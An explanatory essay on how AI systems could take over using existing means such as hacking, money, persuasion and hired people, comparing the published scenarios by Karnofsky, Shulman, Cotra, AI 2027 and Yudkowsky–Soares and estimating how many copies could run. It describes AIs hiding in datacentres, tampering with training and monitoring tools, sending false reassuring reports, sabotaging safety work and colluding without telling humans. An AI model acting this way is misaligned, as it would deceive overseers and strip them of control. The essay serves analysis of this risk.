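# AI takeover without new technology: hacking, money, persuasion and hired people

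## What a low-tech takeover story is and why people tell one

An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, in a way humans cannot reverse. Philosophers, AI researchers and bloggers have written accounts of how this could happen since at least the 2000s. Many of these accounts depend on the AI inventing something humanity has no defence against. Others describe a low-tech route, which uses only tools and institutions that already exist, such as the internet, markets and hired labour. On this route, AI systems run many copies of themselves, break into computers, get money, win over or deceive people, and pay humans to act for them.

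Training an AI model produces a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. Each running instance is a copy, and a developer can run as many copies at once from the same weights as the hardware allows. An agent is a model set up to carry out tasks by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend.

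Human-level AI can do roughly any task a skilled person could do remotely from a computer, such as writing software or trading shares, but not physical work such as carrying a box. Superintelligence is AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's argument, calls that definition provocative but fuzzy. The fuzziness matters for storytelling because a character defined as better than everybody at everything has no obvious limit on what it does next.

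### The older story and the charge of magic

In the older takeover story, a superintelligence invents a decisive technology and humanity loses before it understands the threat. The standard example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and involves molecular nanotechnology, or machines built at the scale of molecules. Yudkowsky offered a 2022 version as a "lower-bound model", meaning the least that a sufficiently powerful intelligence could do.

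Many readers thought this was magic described in scientific terms. In the spring of 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* that the causal story from a training run to the death of all life had "a few too many gaps" to fill in. He was spending that year at OpenAI working on AI safety. In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2023) wrote that large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would not end humanity because there was "no plausible mechanism" by which they could. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, reported that he had read the literature of AI doom without finding a pathway from AI to extinction. In an earlier column, he had pointed out that no apocalyptic prediction has come true so far.

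Critics still make this complaint. Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, reviewed a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares and concluded that it makes an extraordinary claim without the extraordinary evidence it needs. Newport states a similar verdict in the title *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*. The most careful version may be a reader's comment under an article by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and has published its own list of ways an AI could take power. The commenter wrote that fast takeover stories seem to assume omniscience. The commenter argued that knowledge requires testing and nobody has data on subjugating all of humanity at once, so the AI will make mistakes, and on a task this hard those mistakes should be enough to make it fail.

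A low-tech story addresses much of this by replacing the invention with things people already do. Thieves steal money through computers, swindlers talk strangers out of their savings, and companies hire contractors they never meet. The reader doesn't have to assume a power that nobody has seen, and researchers can test many of the steps on AI systems that exist now. The commenter's point about practice is also somewhat weaker here, since an AI can rehearse fraud or trading on a small scale, which it cannot do with conquering the planet.

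In a low-tech story, the AI works through existing institutions, so it has to deal with banks, police, auditors and rival AI systems that an AI with an irresistible weapon could ignore. Skeptics who would have objected that there is no mechanism can object instead that the mechanism would fail. That is a better objection, because evidence can count for or against it.

Removing the nanotechnology also leaves some of the sceptics' points unanswered. Aaronson could just as easily imagine a story that starts with GPT-5 and ends with the world saved, and saw no reason to call the fatal one a thousand times more likely. Smith's claim was narrower than its most quoted line suggests, because it was about programs that produced text when a person typed to them and could not operate a bank account. Smith allowed that some later, more general AI might kill everyone.

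That claim was soon out of date because, as Smith explained in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* in February 2026, code is also a language, and models had learned to write it and to act on their own as agents. Smith's change of mind had nothing to do with nanotechnology. Smith still thinks a robot uprising is some way off, because AI will need humans to act for it in the physical world for years, and worries most about a human terrorist who uses AI to design viruses.

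Sceptics used to say they would panic once AI agents broke out of containment, conspired to hack websites and solved famous problems in mathematics. In September, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that these things had now happened, and that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation in our lifetimes. The post does not supply the missing steps between a training run and a catastrophe. Aaronson changed his mind because the systems had become so capable, which makes the steps easier to believe but does not show that one leads to the next.

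### From the 2014 request to Karnofsky

People in the field had noticed the weakness of the nanotechnology story long before. In 2014 *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, repeated Yudkowsky's example on MIRI's behalf and asked what else an AI might do if that route were unavailable. The post requested plausible ways for an AI to get from an internet-connected computer to control of substantial physical resources, using technology that ordinary scientists expected within 15 years and little nanotechnology or quantum computing.

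The post gave two reasons for asking. Concrete routes help people prepare, and a concrete picture of doom probably motivates people more than an abstract argument does. The second reason has at least anecdotal support. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a 2026 forum post, describes reading Yudkowsky's arguments in 2022 and finding them intellectually convincing, though they "didn't feel that real" until a swarm of AI agents was in the news.

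The replies in 2014 already included most of the low-tech methods. One commenter thought large-scale hacking was the most likely route. Another proposed that the AI run a very successful and entirely legal business. A third imagined an AI that worked online under thousands of invented identities and funded people who never learned who was paying them.

Other commenters disliked the whole exercise. One called it a request for "scary stories" and compared the results to the underpants gnomes, cartoon characters whose business plan is missing its middle step. This commenter wrote that real analysis would begin with pages of stated assumptions about the available technology, the AI's hardware needs and its motives. Another offered a parody set in 1920, in which an AI does arithmetic over the telephone, outcompetes every human clerk, ends up handling the accounts of every large company, and so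 takes over the world. The parody illustrates a real flaw in stories where only the villain benefits from a technology. When technology makes a skill easier to obtain, it usually does so for everyone, including the villain's competitors.

Two more objections from that thread apply to low-tech stories in particular. The first is that an AI running a corporation may be able to do only what people will accept from a chief executive. It could negotiate a merger, but staff might refuse an order to make nerve gas. The second is that being able to break something falls well short of being able to use it. The malicious software Stuxnet reportedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges, but it did not give anyone remote control of the Iranian nuclear programme.

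Bostrom's book appeared the same year and supplied a more orderly inventory. It names six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 8*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, pairs each with its use:

| Superpower | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
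| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, getting support, steering what people do |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on taking over |

Except for intelligence amplification and technology research, this list describes things that governments, companies and criminals do every day. So the high-tech story already contained the low-tech one. However, Grace explains that Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. In Bostrom's sequence, the AI first improves itself to that level, and only then prepares in secret and acts in the open.

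The computer scientist Ernest Davis attacked the underlying assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a supercomputer's relation to us with a man's relation to a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relation to a mouse, since elephants have much bigger brains than mice but do not control the world.

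Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) avoids that dispute. It briefly covers the case from superpowers, then sets it aside and supposes that AI systems are only about as capable as people. Karnofsky argues that they could still come to outnumber humans and command more resources, and that humanity would be in trouble if they then coordinated against it. The essay compares this to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming, even though none of those humans is a genius or has a body on Earth.

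This meets Davis's objection, since the advantage comes from numbers and needs no leap in intelligence. The argument also doesn't depend on Newport's fairy tale. But Karnofsky's version is not strictly low-tech, because its AI systems do research and some of the ways they could win involve new weapons and robots. A story can leave out superintelligence and still include invention, or the reverse. Karnofsky limits how clever the AI is but allows for invention, while the 2014 request was for a story with little exotic technology and no limit on the AI's cleverness. A story that leaves out both superintelligence and invention assumes the least, and its AI has to rely entirely on numbers, money and people's cooperation.

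### Motive, ability and death

Arguments about takeover often fail to separate whether AI systems would want to take over, whether they could if they tried, and whether anyone would die.

Several of the sceptics' best-known objections concern whether an AI would want to take over. Shermer doubted that a computer would "want" anything, since that would seem to require emotions. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (March 2023), Aaronson challenged the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Aaronson conceded that a brilliant mind devoted to making paperclips is possible, but argued that producing one would take some effort, because education tends to improve people's goals as well as their skill in reaching them. Someone who holds this view can accept that an AI could carry out every step of a low-tech takeover story and still not worry that one would,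 so findings about hacking or money won't settle the disagreement.

Karnofsky sets motive aside by asking readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" humans keep designing AI systems that work together to overthrow them. He then argues only about ability. He reasons that very few things could end civilisation if they tried, so anything that could is worth worrying about before anyone has worked out whether it will try. Low-tech stories generally assume the motive in the same way and argue about ability.

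Their conclusions are therefore conditional on AI systems attempting a takeover. A reader who thinks a serious attempt would succeed half the time, but sees only a one in fifty chance that AI systems will ever make one, should put the risk of takeover at one in a hundred, however good the story is. Whether AI systems would try may also depend on whether they could succeed. Karnofsky compares them to a population before a revolution, which mostly behaves itself until it sees a real chance of winning. If that comparison holds, good behaviour from systems too weak to win is weak evidence of what they would do later.

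An AI takeover would not necessarily kill people. Karnofsky uses "defeat" to cover people being killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. One of the scenarios from 80,000 Hours may end with humans alive but with no influence over their future. Smith (2026), in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, considers humanity's destiny already mostly out of its hands, but separates this from the fear of being killed, since people might end up merely "comfortably impotent".

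*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025) argues that killing every last person would not be easy. Michael Vermeer is a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute known for work on national security. His argument is about extinction, and it could be entirely right without showing that takeover would be hard, because conquerors have seldom needed to kill everyone. Extinction could also happen without takeover. In the virus scenario that worries Smith most, everyone might die without any AI system having taken control.

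If we assume a motive and leave extinction aside, a low-tech story has six parts: copies, computers, money, persuasion, hired people and physical force. These parts depend on one another. Copies need computers to run on, and somebody has to pay for the computers or steal them. Money buys the help of human proxies, people who act in the physical or legal world on an AI's behalf, knowingly or not, and persuasion can win help that money cannot buy. Physical force matters most, because people who still hold it can undo the rest. The commenter who complained of omniscience made this point too, arguing that the AI would lose a fight today because it needs electricity to live and humans do not.

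## How the published stories go, from first copies to loss of human control

In an appendix to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky tells two versions of his story as examples of how a huge population of AIs could stop people from switching them off. One is set in a world that uses human-level AI everywhere, and the other in a world that holds back from doing so. He calls the appendix necessarily speculative.

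### Many AIs, or only one

In the world that uses AI freely, it is mostly people who make AIs numerous and powerful, because doing so is profitable. The company with the first human-level AI soon runs hundreds of millions of copies. Some copies look for ways to run even more of them on the same hardware, and others develop trading strategies and new technologies. As more businesses adopt the systems, AIs start taking part in high-level decisions and perhaps operating cars, robots and military drones. Karnofsky assumes that all the AIs are misaligned, but they mostly behave well, though people occasionally catch one stealing or lying. People keep using AI anyway, and the AIs keep growing in number and taking on more responsibilities.

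These AIs could still lose nearly everything in a day, because most of the servers are in a few places that people could attack or shut down if the AIs' intentions became obvious. So the AIs need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", meaning property they control, where they can safely run servers and factories, do research and build military equipment.

The simplest way for the AIs to get a headquarters is to have human allies hold it for them. The AIs win these allies over by deceiving them, threatening them, or promising to treat them well once AIs are in charge, a promise that might be honest. They give the allies valuable inventions and ways of making money, and the allies rent servers and buy property in their own names. Karnofsky thinks the authorities could find the danger very hard to detect, because anyone who investigated would find a person who owns a building full of computers,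 which is legal and fairly common. He also suggests that AIs could use a company's servers as a headquarters while making them appear busy with the company's work, or make a deal with a government for protection.

The headquarters gives the AIs a place to build up power that people can't easily take back. The AIs there earn money, buy more computers and build more factories. By the time outsiders are sure what the place is for, attacking it may not be worth the losses, as is true of attacking many fairly small countries today. AIs elsewhere then start to cooperate with it. People can switch off the ones they notice, but then they lose the use of their own servers and robots.

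Legally owning a headquarters helps the AIs hide it much more than it helps them defend it, because courts and police seize property when they have a reason to. The plan therefore depends on a period when the headquarters is already dangerous but doesn't yet look dangerous. Karnofsky expects outsiders to see during this period that the AIs want autonomy and are doing some unethical things, but he thinks the full scale of the threat could easily stay unclear.

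In the world that holds back, people restrict human-level AI to a tiny share of the available computers. Karnofsky thinks this is in many ways more dangerous, though it sounds safer, because anyone who can rent enough of the remaining computers can create a large number of AIs. He describes this with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". In his story, a single AI breaks into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, recruits a few human allies and starts making money. The money pays for more server space, until the allies are running a huge number of AIs. They face little competition for servers, because hardly anyone else is running human-level AI. To an outsider, this might look like a group of people renting servers to trade on financial markets.

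In Karnofsky's scenario, where AI is everywhere, the AIs already have computers and money, but copies working for thousands of different owners must all turn on those owners at about the same time. A lone AI doesn't have this problem, because its allies are copies of itself. Its difficulty comes at the start, when a handful of copies must stay hidden and earn enough money to keep running. A government that confined AI to a few machines would prevent Karnofsky's scenario but, if he is right, would make a takeover by a lone AI easier.

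### Bodies, rivals and warning signs

Karnofsky briefly answers several common objections, including the question of how an AI without a body could be dangerous. He replies that it could recruit humans, make money, and remotely operate robots and military equipment.

Another objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so none of them could bring down civilisation. Karnofsky accepts this as a reasonable reply to many horror stories about military technology. He thinks it fails here because the AIs on every side might have goals that differ from humans' goals and be willing to work together. In that case, the outcome would depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans.

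Much depends on that willingness, and Karnofsky says little about how it would come about. A footnote says that AIs could coordinate in many ways, for instance by opening email accounts and writing to each other. But being able to write to another AI doesn't mean trusting it with a conspiracy. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) argues that billions of highly competent AI agents could exist by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, and that developers might not need to align them perfectly to prevent widespread collusion.

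In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately found a way to communicate, and many attacked the AI company Hugging Face together. A few considered telling a human, but all decided against it. Dwarkesh Patel suggested on his podcast that the agents cooperated so readily partly because they were the same model with similar prompts, so "it's like one guy". The incident is some evidence for Karnofsky's view when the AIs are copies of one model, but little evidence about whether models from rival companies would join in. Patel thinks a wider variety of models might help, since an independently trained one may be more likely to report a conspiracy.

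Karnofsky also expects some warning signs but doubts that seeing them would be enough for people to stop a takeover. His comparison with revolutions applies here too, because the fighting can start quickly. But plenty of uprisings fail because a government acted on the signs in time.

### Cotra's version inside an AI company

Ajeya Cotra wrote the report that Karnofsky used to estimate how many copies a developer could run. In the summer of 2026 she was one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and that August she published a takeover sequence that needs neither an escape nor secret property. She gave a longer version on the Dwarkesh Podcast. It goes roughly like this:

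1. Agents inside an AI company get hold of a small share of its computers and start 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 further agents that no human launched or knows about. Cotra calls this a rogue deployment.
2. The company trains a new model every few weeks. The rogue agents bring each new model into the group, or tamper with its training data to make it loyal to them.
3. They interfere with the systems that could expose them, including the AI tools that staff use to check on other AIs.
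4. The company hands over more and more of its work to AI, until the rogue agents control its operations and the development of future systems.
5. By then governments and militaries may depend on those systems, which would let the agents seize hard power, the ability to compel by force as armies and police do.

Cotra worries most about rogue agents inside the AI company, though she doesn't rule out others elsewhere on the internet. The company has a huge pool of computing power, and employee-level access might be enough to use it. The agents could also "hitch a ride on the intelligence explosion", the period when AI systems speed up AI research to produce better AI systems. An escaped AI would have to improve itself or fall behind. In Karnofsky's terms, the AI company becomes the headquarters, and its owners keep paying for the electricity. The agents need a great deal of human help, but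 people can give it without knowing they are helping rogue agents.

The investigation shows how rogue agents could mislead the people checking on them. Cotra and her colleagues relied heavily on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the agents' records, and would have had no protection if it had lied. She says AI tools already make so many odd mistakes that an investigator who noticed a deliberate error would probably blame sloppiness.

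She thought a persistent rogue deployment might already be possible, and quite likely would be within six months unless security improved dramatically. That forecast covers only the initial foothold. She is much less certain when AI will be doing most AI research, and doesn't think slower progress would necessarily save us. More time gives humans more chances to notice the rogue agents, but the agents could wait for better models.

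The agents in the July attack didn't plot patiently, and they hardly thought about humans at all. OpenAI reported that when agents later gained administrator access to the computers they were running on, they were so conspicuous that its security team soon shut them down. Cotra thinks this reassurance is fragile. The agents tried to fool an automated scorer because they expected one to check their work, and the same models have a sophisticated understanding of people when they act as chatbots. She may be right, but in this part of her sequence she is predicting what such agents would do if they expected a human to check.

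The evidence is also much weaker for the end of the sequence than for the start. The early steps extend things that AI agents have recently done, while the last step depends on choices that armed forces haven't yet made. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, thinks militaries are unlikely to hand over enough control for that step to work.

### Shulman's choice between waiting and acting early

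Shulman had described much the same turning point in June 2023, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He argued that humans could lose control early and without noticing. Everything people use to train, monitor and restrain an AI is software. An AI that can break into the servers it runs on can change that software, and its developers will keep getting reassuring reports about a system they no longer control. Giant server farms are easy to find, so the AI may do better by staying where it is and appearing obedient than by escaping.

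From there the story can go two ways. In one, the AIs wait while humans build what the AIs need. Countries that distrust each other race to build automated factories and then robotic armies, using software the AIs have already compromised. The takeover could then happen when a government gives its army an order and the army doesn't obey.

The AIs might act sooner if they feared discovery or expected a newer generation of AIs to replace them. They would then favour methods that take a lot of knowledge and little equipment. They could steal money and use it to hire people, including criminals. Patel objected that opening a bank account takes a physical person and that the financial system is full of delays. Shulman agreed that nobody will build a national military by stealing tens of billions of dollars, but said the money was only a way to start acting quietly.

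The AIs would also bargain with governments. Countries behind in AI might trade land, workers and server farms for advanced technology. Patel hoped that no government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army. Shulman answered that each government would know that another might accept the offer.

He compared this to the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Local peoples who resented Aztec rule made up the overwhelming majority of the forces that overthrew the empire, and the Spanish gradually subjugated those allies too. A small group can therefore win mainly by exploiting other people's quarrels. But the Spanish also had superior weapons, which won local battles and made the Spanish worth joining. An AI with no army needs some substitute for those weapons. In Shulman's account, this is largely the threat of a biological weapon, which would make governments hesitate to destroy the server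 farms. Without that threat, the AI has money, hired help and some foreign allies, but it runs on computers that any major military could bomb.

Shulman sees persuasion as one tool among several that might tip the balance. When Patel brought up propaganda from a superhuman chatbot, Shulman replied that "none of that is a magic weapon" and that people resist persuasion a good deal.

In the interview excerpted in *Carl Shulman on AI takeover mechanisms and more*, Shulman put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at "one in four or one in five", depending on the day. He might have said 10 per cent in the 2000s, when he expected more time to prepare. His estimate was no higher because dangerous motives might develop late in training, when developers would already have AI help in detecting them.

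The three writers share ideas, so the similarities between their accounts are weaker evidence than if they had worked independently. Karnofsky took his numbers from Cotra's report and thanked Shulman for discussing the essay with him.

### Two stories from 2025

AI 2027, a scenario published online in 2025, is close to Shulman's version in which the AIs wait, but adds dates and characters. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, develops a model called Agent-4 that is better at AI research than any human. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are running at about 50 times human speed. Agent-4 is misaligned but doesn't try to leave its datacentre, because it will get to design its successor as long as it seems trustworthy. It also handles the company's cybersecurity.

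Researchers notice that Agent-4 performs better on some safety work when they add random noise to the model, which suggests it had been using some of its ability to sabotage that work. Somebody leaks their memo to the press. An oversight committee of executives and officials then has to decide whether to stop using the model while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The scenario has two endings, and in the one that leads to disaster, the committee votes 6–4 to continue.

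Agent-4 then builds Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4, and the company runs 400,000 copies. Agent-5 gains influence through ordinary corporate politics and lobbying. The writers think their plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, and they deliberately avoid claiming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. Generals and members of Congress come to depend on Agent-5's advice. In 2028 it reaches an understanding with the Chinese AI, and each persuades its own side that the other is building terrifying weapons. Both countries set up special zones where AI directs the construction of factories, and by the end of the year these factories are making a million robots a month. Once there are enough robots, the AI kills all humans with a biological weapon.

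In this story the warning comes in time but a committee narrowly overrules it, so Karnofsky's doubt about warning signs becomes a question of how institutions behave under competitive pressure. The story explains the deal between the two AIs in much less detail. It also gives OpenBrain a clear lead within the United States, which looked less realistic by early 2026. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) therefore starts from a closer race, with two American competitors each only a month behind.

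In Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by contrast, the AI, Sable, does escape. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company called Galvanic runs Sable overnight on 200,000 AI chips to work on hard mathematical problems. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous, but holds back to avoid attention. It also shapes its own further training so that later copies will follow its plan. After customers start using it, Sable steals its own weights and sets up an unmonitored copy on 2,000 chips. It then gains contact with the public by replacing a smaller model that Galvanic is about to release with a version of its own design.

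For some months Sable does only the kinds of things that people do. It steals and swindles, works as a remote freelancer, befriends lonely people, bribes researchers, sabotages rival AI projects and pays a human intermediary to keep robots in a barn. It then causes a pandemic, and humanity needs every available AI chip to find treatments, and robots to replace the workers who died. Sable becomes a superintelligence and invents nanotechnology only after all this.

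Kraus objects that society in the book notices far too little. Intelligence agencies blame Sable's hacking on a human group, and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. Events since his review partly support his objection. Investigators traced the Hugging Face attack to AI agents and published their findings. A real Sable would have faced more suspicion than the one in the book, although the agents in that attack made little effort to hide from humans.

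Yudkowsky and Soares predict only the story's ending, not its plot, as one can predict that a strong chess program will beat a person without knowing its moves. On the book's website, under *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario and could have skipped from Sable's first night straight to superintelligence. So their argument doesn't depend on the months of theft and freelancing, which are there to make the story easier to follow and to show how many options an escaped AI would have.

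Shulman takes nearly the opposite view of what a story is for. He argues that if a takeover is likely, it shouldn't be very hard to outline roughly how one might happen, even if the AI would find a better plan. He therefore treats a step that wouldn't work as a reason to doubt that a takeover is likely, at least if its replacements wouldn't work either, while they treat it only as a reason to tell another story.

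### How low-tech the stories are

| Story | AI ability assumed | Number of copies | Human help needed | New weapons or robots later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, AI everywhere | Human-level | Hundreds of millions at first | Businesses that use AI; allies who own the headquarters | Robots and military equipment, perhaps biological weapons |
| Karnofsky, lone AI | Human-level | One, then a few, then a huge number | A few allies who rent servers | Not spelled out |
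| Shulman, AIs wait | Able to do most AI research, then far more | Not given | Governments and companies that build robots, unaware | Robot armies |
| Shulman, AIs act early | Far beyond today's in fields such as biology | Not given | Hired people, criminals, countries behind in AI | Biological weapons as a threat, then robots |
| Cotra | Slightly above mid-2026 models, then rising fast | 100 to 10,000 rogue agents at first | Company staff and governments, unaware | Drones and robots that militaries adopt |
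| AI 2027 | Better than any human at AI research, then superintelligent | 300,000, then 400,000 | Executives, officials and factory workers | A million robots a month, then a biological weapon |
| Sable | Strongly superhuman in mathematics, superintelligent at the end | Many, directed by one copy on 2,000 chips | Intermediaries, bribed researchers, online contacts | Pandemic, robots, nanotechnology |

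All of these stories start with low-tech methods, but nearly all end with something else. Sable's story moves furthest from them. In *More Was Possible*, Collier points out that its plot relies on AI progressing rapidly from below human ability to far above it, and still ends with Yudkowsky's tiny molecular machines. Parts of the story don't need that technology, though. AI in Context, which makes videos about AI, retold it with many separate copies of something closer to today's language models. In a note on its changes to the book's story, it explained that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough for a risky scenario.

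Karnofsky's AIs are only as smart as people, but they could win in three ways: building overwhelming amounts of military equipment, developing extremely powerful weapons, or hacking the world's computers so extensively that they can disable or control most other people's equipment. Only the third could be low-tech from start to finish, and he describes it in little more than a sentence.

Steckler writes that an AI might deal with armies by taking over their existing weapons, building its own, or getting them not to fight. A story in which the AI builds its own arsenal isn't low-tech. Getting armies not to fight could be low-tech if blackmail and promises were enough, but Shulman adds a biological weapon because he expects governments to need a stronger reason not to fight. Cotra's sequence comes closest to the low-tech route, since her agents take over systems that militaries have bought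 for their own purposes. But those systems are drone armies and AI-controlled robots, which militaries don't yet have on the scale she describes.

An AI that killed everyone would also need robots to do the work that people do now, such as keeping its power stations running. One proposal in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an online discussion of this problem, is for an AI to rule a country secretly through human puppets while it builds robots to operate human machinery. The country would be most vulnerable to attack from abroad while the AI was building the robots.

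An AI that kept people alive and working could manage without the robots, perhaps for a long time. But those people would still run the power stations and carry the weapons, so they could take back control if they found out and agreed to act. In a fully low-tech takeover, the AI would have to prevent that using only money, persuasion and control of computers, and none of these stories explains in any detail how it would.

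## Whether very many human-level AIs could outcompete humanity

The AIs in Karnofsky's stories are no cleverer than skilled people, so most of their advantage has to come from their numbers. In a footnote to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he works out how many there could be.

### The calculation

Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level AI takes about 10^30 FLOP (arithmetic operations by a computer) and that running one copy takes about 10^14 FLOP per second. If the developer then uses as much computing to run copies as it used for training, dividing 10^30 by 10^14 gives 10^16 seconds of running time. That is about 300 million copy-years, where a copy-year is one copy running for one year.

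A copy-year is an amount of work, so the number of copies that could run at once also depends on how long training took. If it took a year, the machines used for training could run 300 million copies for the next year. If the same training took three months, the machines must be four times as fast, and they could run 1.2 billion copies for three months.

The result is so large because training a model takes far more computing power than using it. Karnofsky compares this to Windows, which cost Microsoft a great deal to develop but costs a user very little to run.

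He puts the world's working-age population at about 5 billion, so 300 million copies would equal about 6 per cent of it. That percentage understates how much work they could do, because a copy could run all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works 40. At that rate, 300 million copies would work as many hours as roughly 1.3 billion full-time employees.

Karnofsky chose generous values for both inputs. He assumed that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing given by the central estimate in Cotra's report. With the report's estimate, he would have had 30 million copy-years. He also assumed ten times as much computing for training as the report expected to be available in 2036. But he points out that the report's central assumptions put human-level AI later, when training runs would be bigger, and that this would give more copies overall.

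### Income, research and the supply of chips

Karnofsky treats the 300 million copies as a starting point. Their earnings would pay for more hardware, and their research would let the same hardware run more copies. A larger population would then earn more and do more research. Karnofsky thinks the population could quickly reach billions, with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one.

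The income half of this loop works as long as each copy earns more than it costs to run and someone is selling hardware. Earnings would probably cover costs at first. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, an October 2025 estimate by a research group that tracks trends in AI, put the cost of an hour's worth of debugging by GPT-5 at $1 to $10, while a software engineer might be paid $50 to $100 for the same work. But copies competing for the same customers would push the price of their work down towards their running costs, and most of the gain would then go to the customers.

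Hardware is the bigger problem. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Chip production depends on a type of fast memory that is in short supply (Li and Bye, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, 2026), so more money can't speed up this growth much in the short run. Demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply (Sevilla, *Is a compute crunch coming?*, 2026). Rich AIs could outbid other users, but many of the machines they rented would already have been running AI for somebody else. The total number of AIs would grow only as fast as chip production allowed, unless each copy needed less computing power.

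Copies are becoming cheaper to run. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. So if the population exploded as Karnofsky describes, research would probably contribute more to that growth than income would.

### The same calculation with a 2026 figure

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10^26 FLOP to train, a ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed this in a post on X in December, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post about the disclosure, notes that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A commenter on that post points out that the strongest models, Mythos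 and Fable, may have used more, because McCandlish said only "most".

By Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run a human-level AI, 10^26 FLOP is enough for 10^12 seconds, or at most about 32,000 copies running for a year. That is the size of one large company's workforce, far too small to count as a rival civilisation.

Karnofsky's estimate that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second dates from 2022, but it holds up fairly well. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP to produce one token, and that it uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that would take a person an hour. Together these imply roughly 3 × 10^12 to 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP per second for a copy working at a human pace, which puts Karnofsky's figure towards the upper end of the range. At those rates, 10^26 FLOP is enough for about 19,000 to 1.1 million copy-years. This combines one company's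 training figure with an estimate of the compute used to run another company's model, so only the order of magnitude means much.

But none of these figures limits the number of copies. Karnofsky used training compute to estimate how much hardware a developer would own, which was reasonable if training was going to use nearly all of it. In practice, developers also buy huge numbers of chips to serve their customers. Epoch AI estimated that running models took about 44 per cent of OpenAI's computing power in late 2025. The number of copies that can run at once is the computing power available for running models divided by the amount one copy needs, regardless of the size of the training run.

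The world's capacity for running AI agents is also growing faster than its computing power. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li estimated in November 2026 that this capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Running an agent depends on more than arithmetic, so chips can improve much more at running models than their FLOP per second would indicate, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief*.

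Karnofsky's method also makes an AI that is expensive to train look more dangerous than an equally capable one that is cheap to train, because the expensive one implies more hardware. The cheap one ought to worry us at least as much, because a developer could train it sooner, more groups could afford to train it, and the hardware that serves customers would still be there to run it.

### How many copies could run at once

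Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for OpenAI was about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The interval is wide mostly because nobody knows how much AI output equals a day of human work. GPT-5 was producing around 19 trillion tokens a day. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, or about 240,000 tokens, that output would equal the work of about 80 million people. Based on the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks, the figure was between 2.4 million and 24 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate for the human brain, 10^15 FLOP per second, gives only about 100,000 people.

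The middle of these figures is close to an older guess by the researcher Tom Davidson. *Counting AGIs* quotes him predicting 3 million copies of GPT-5 running in parallel and ten times as many of GPT-6.

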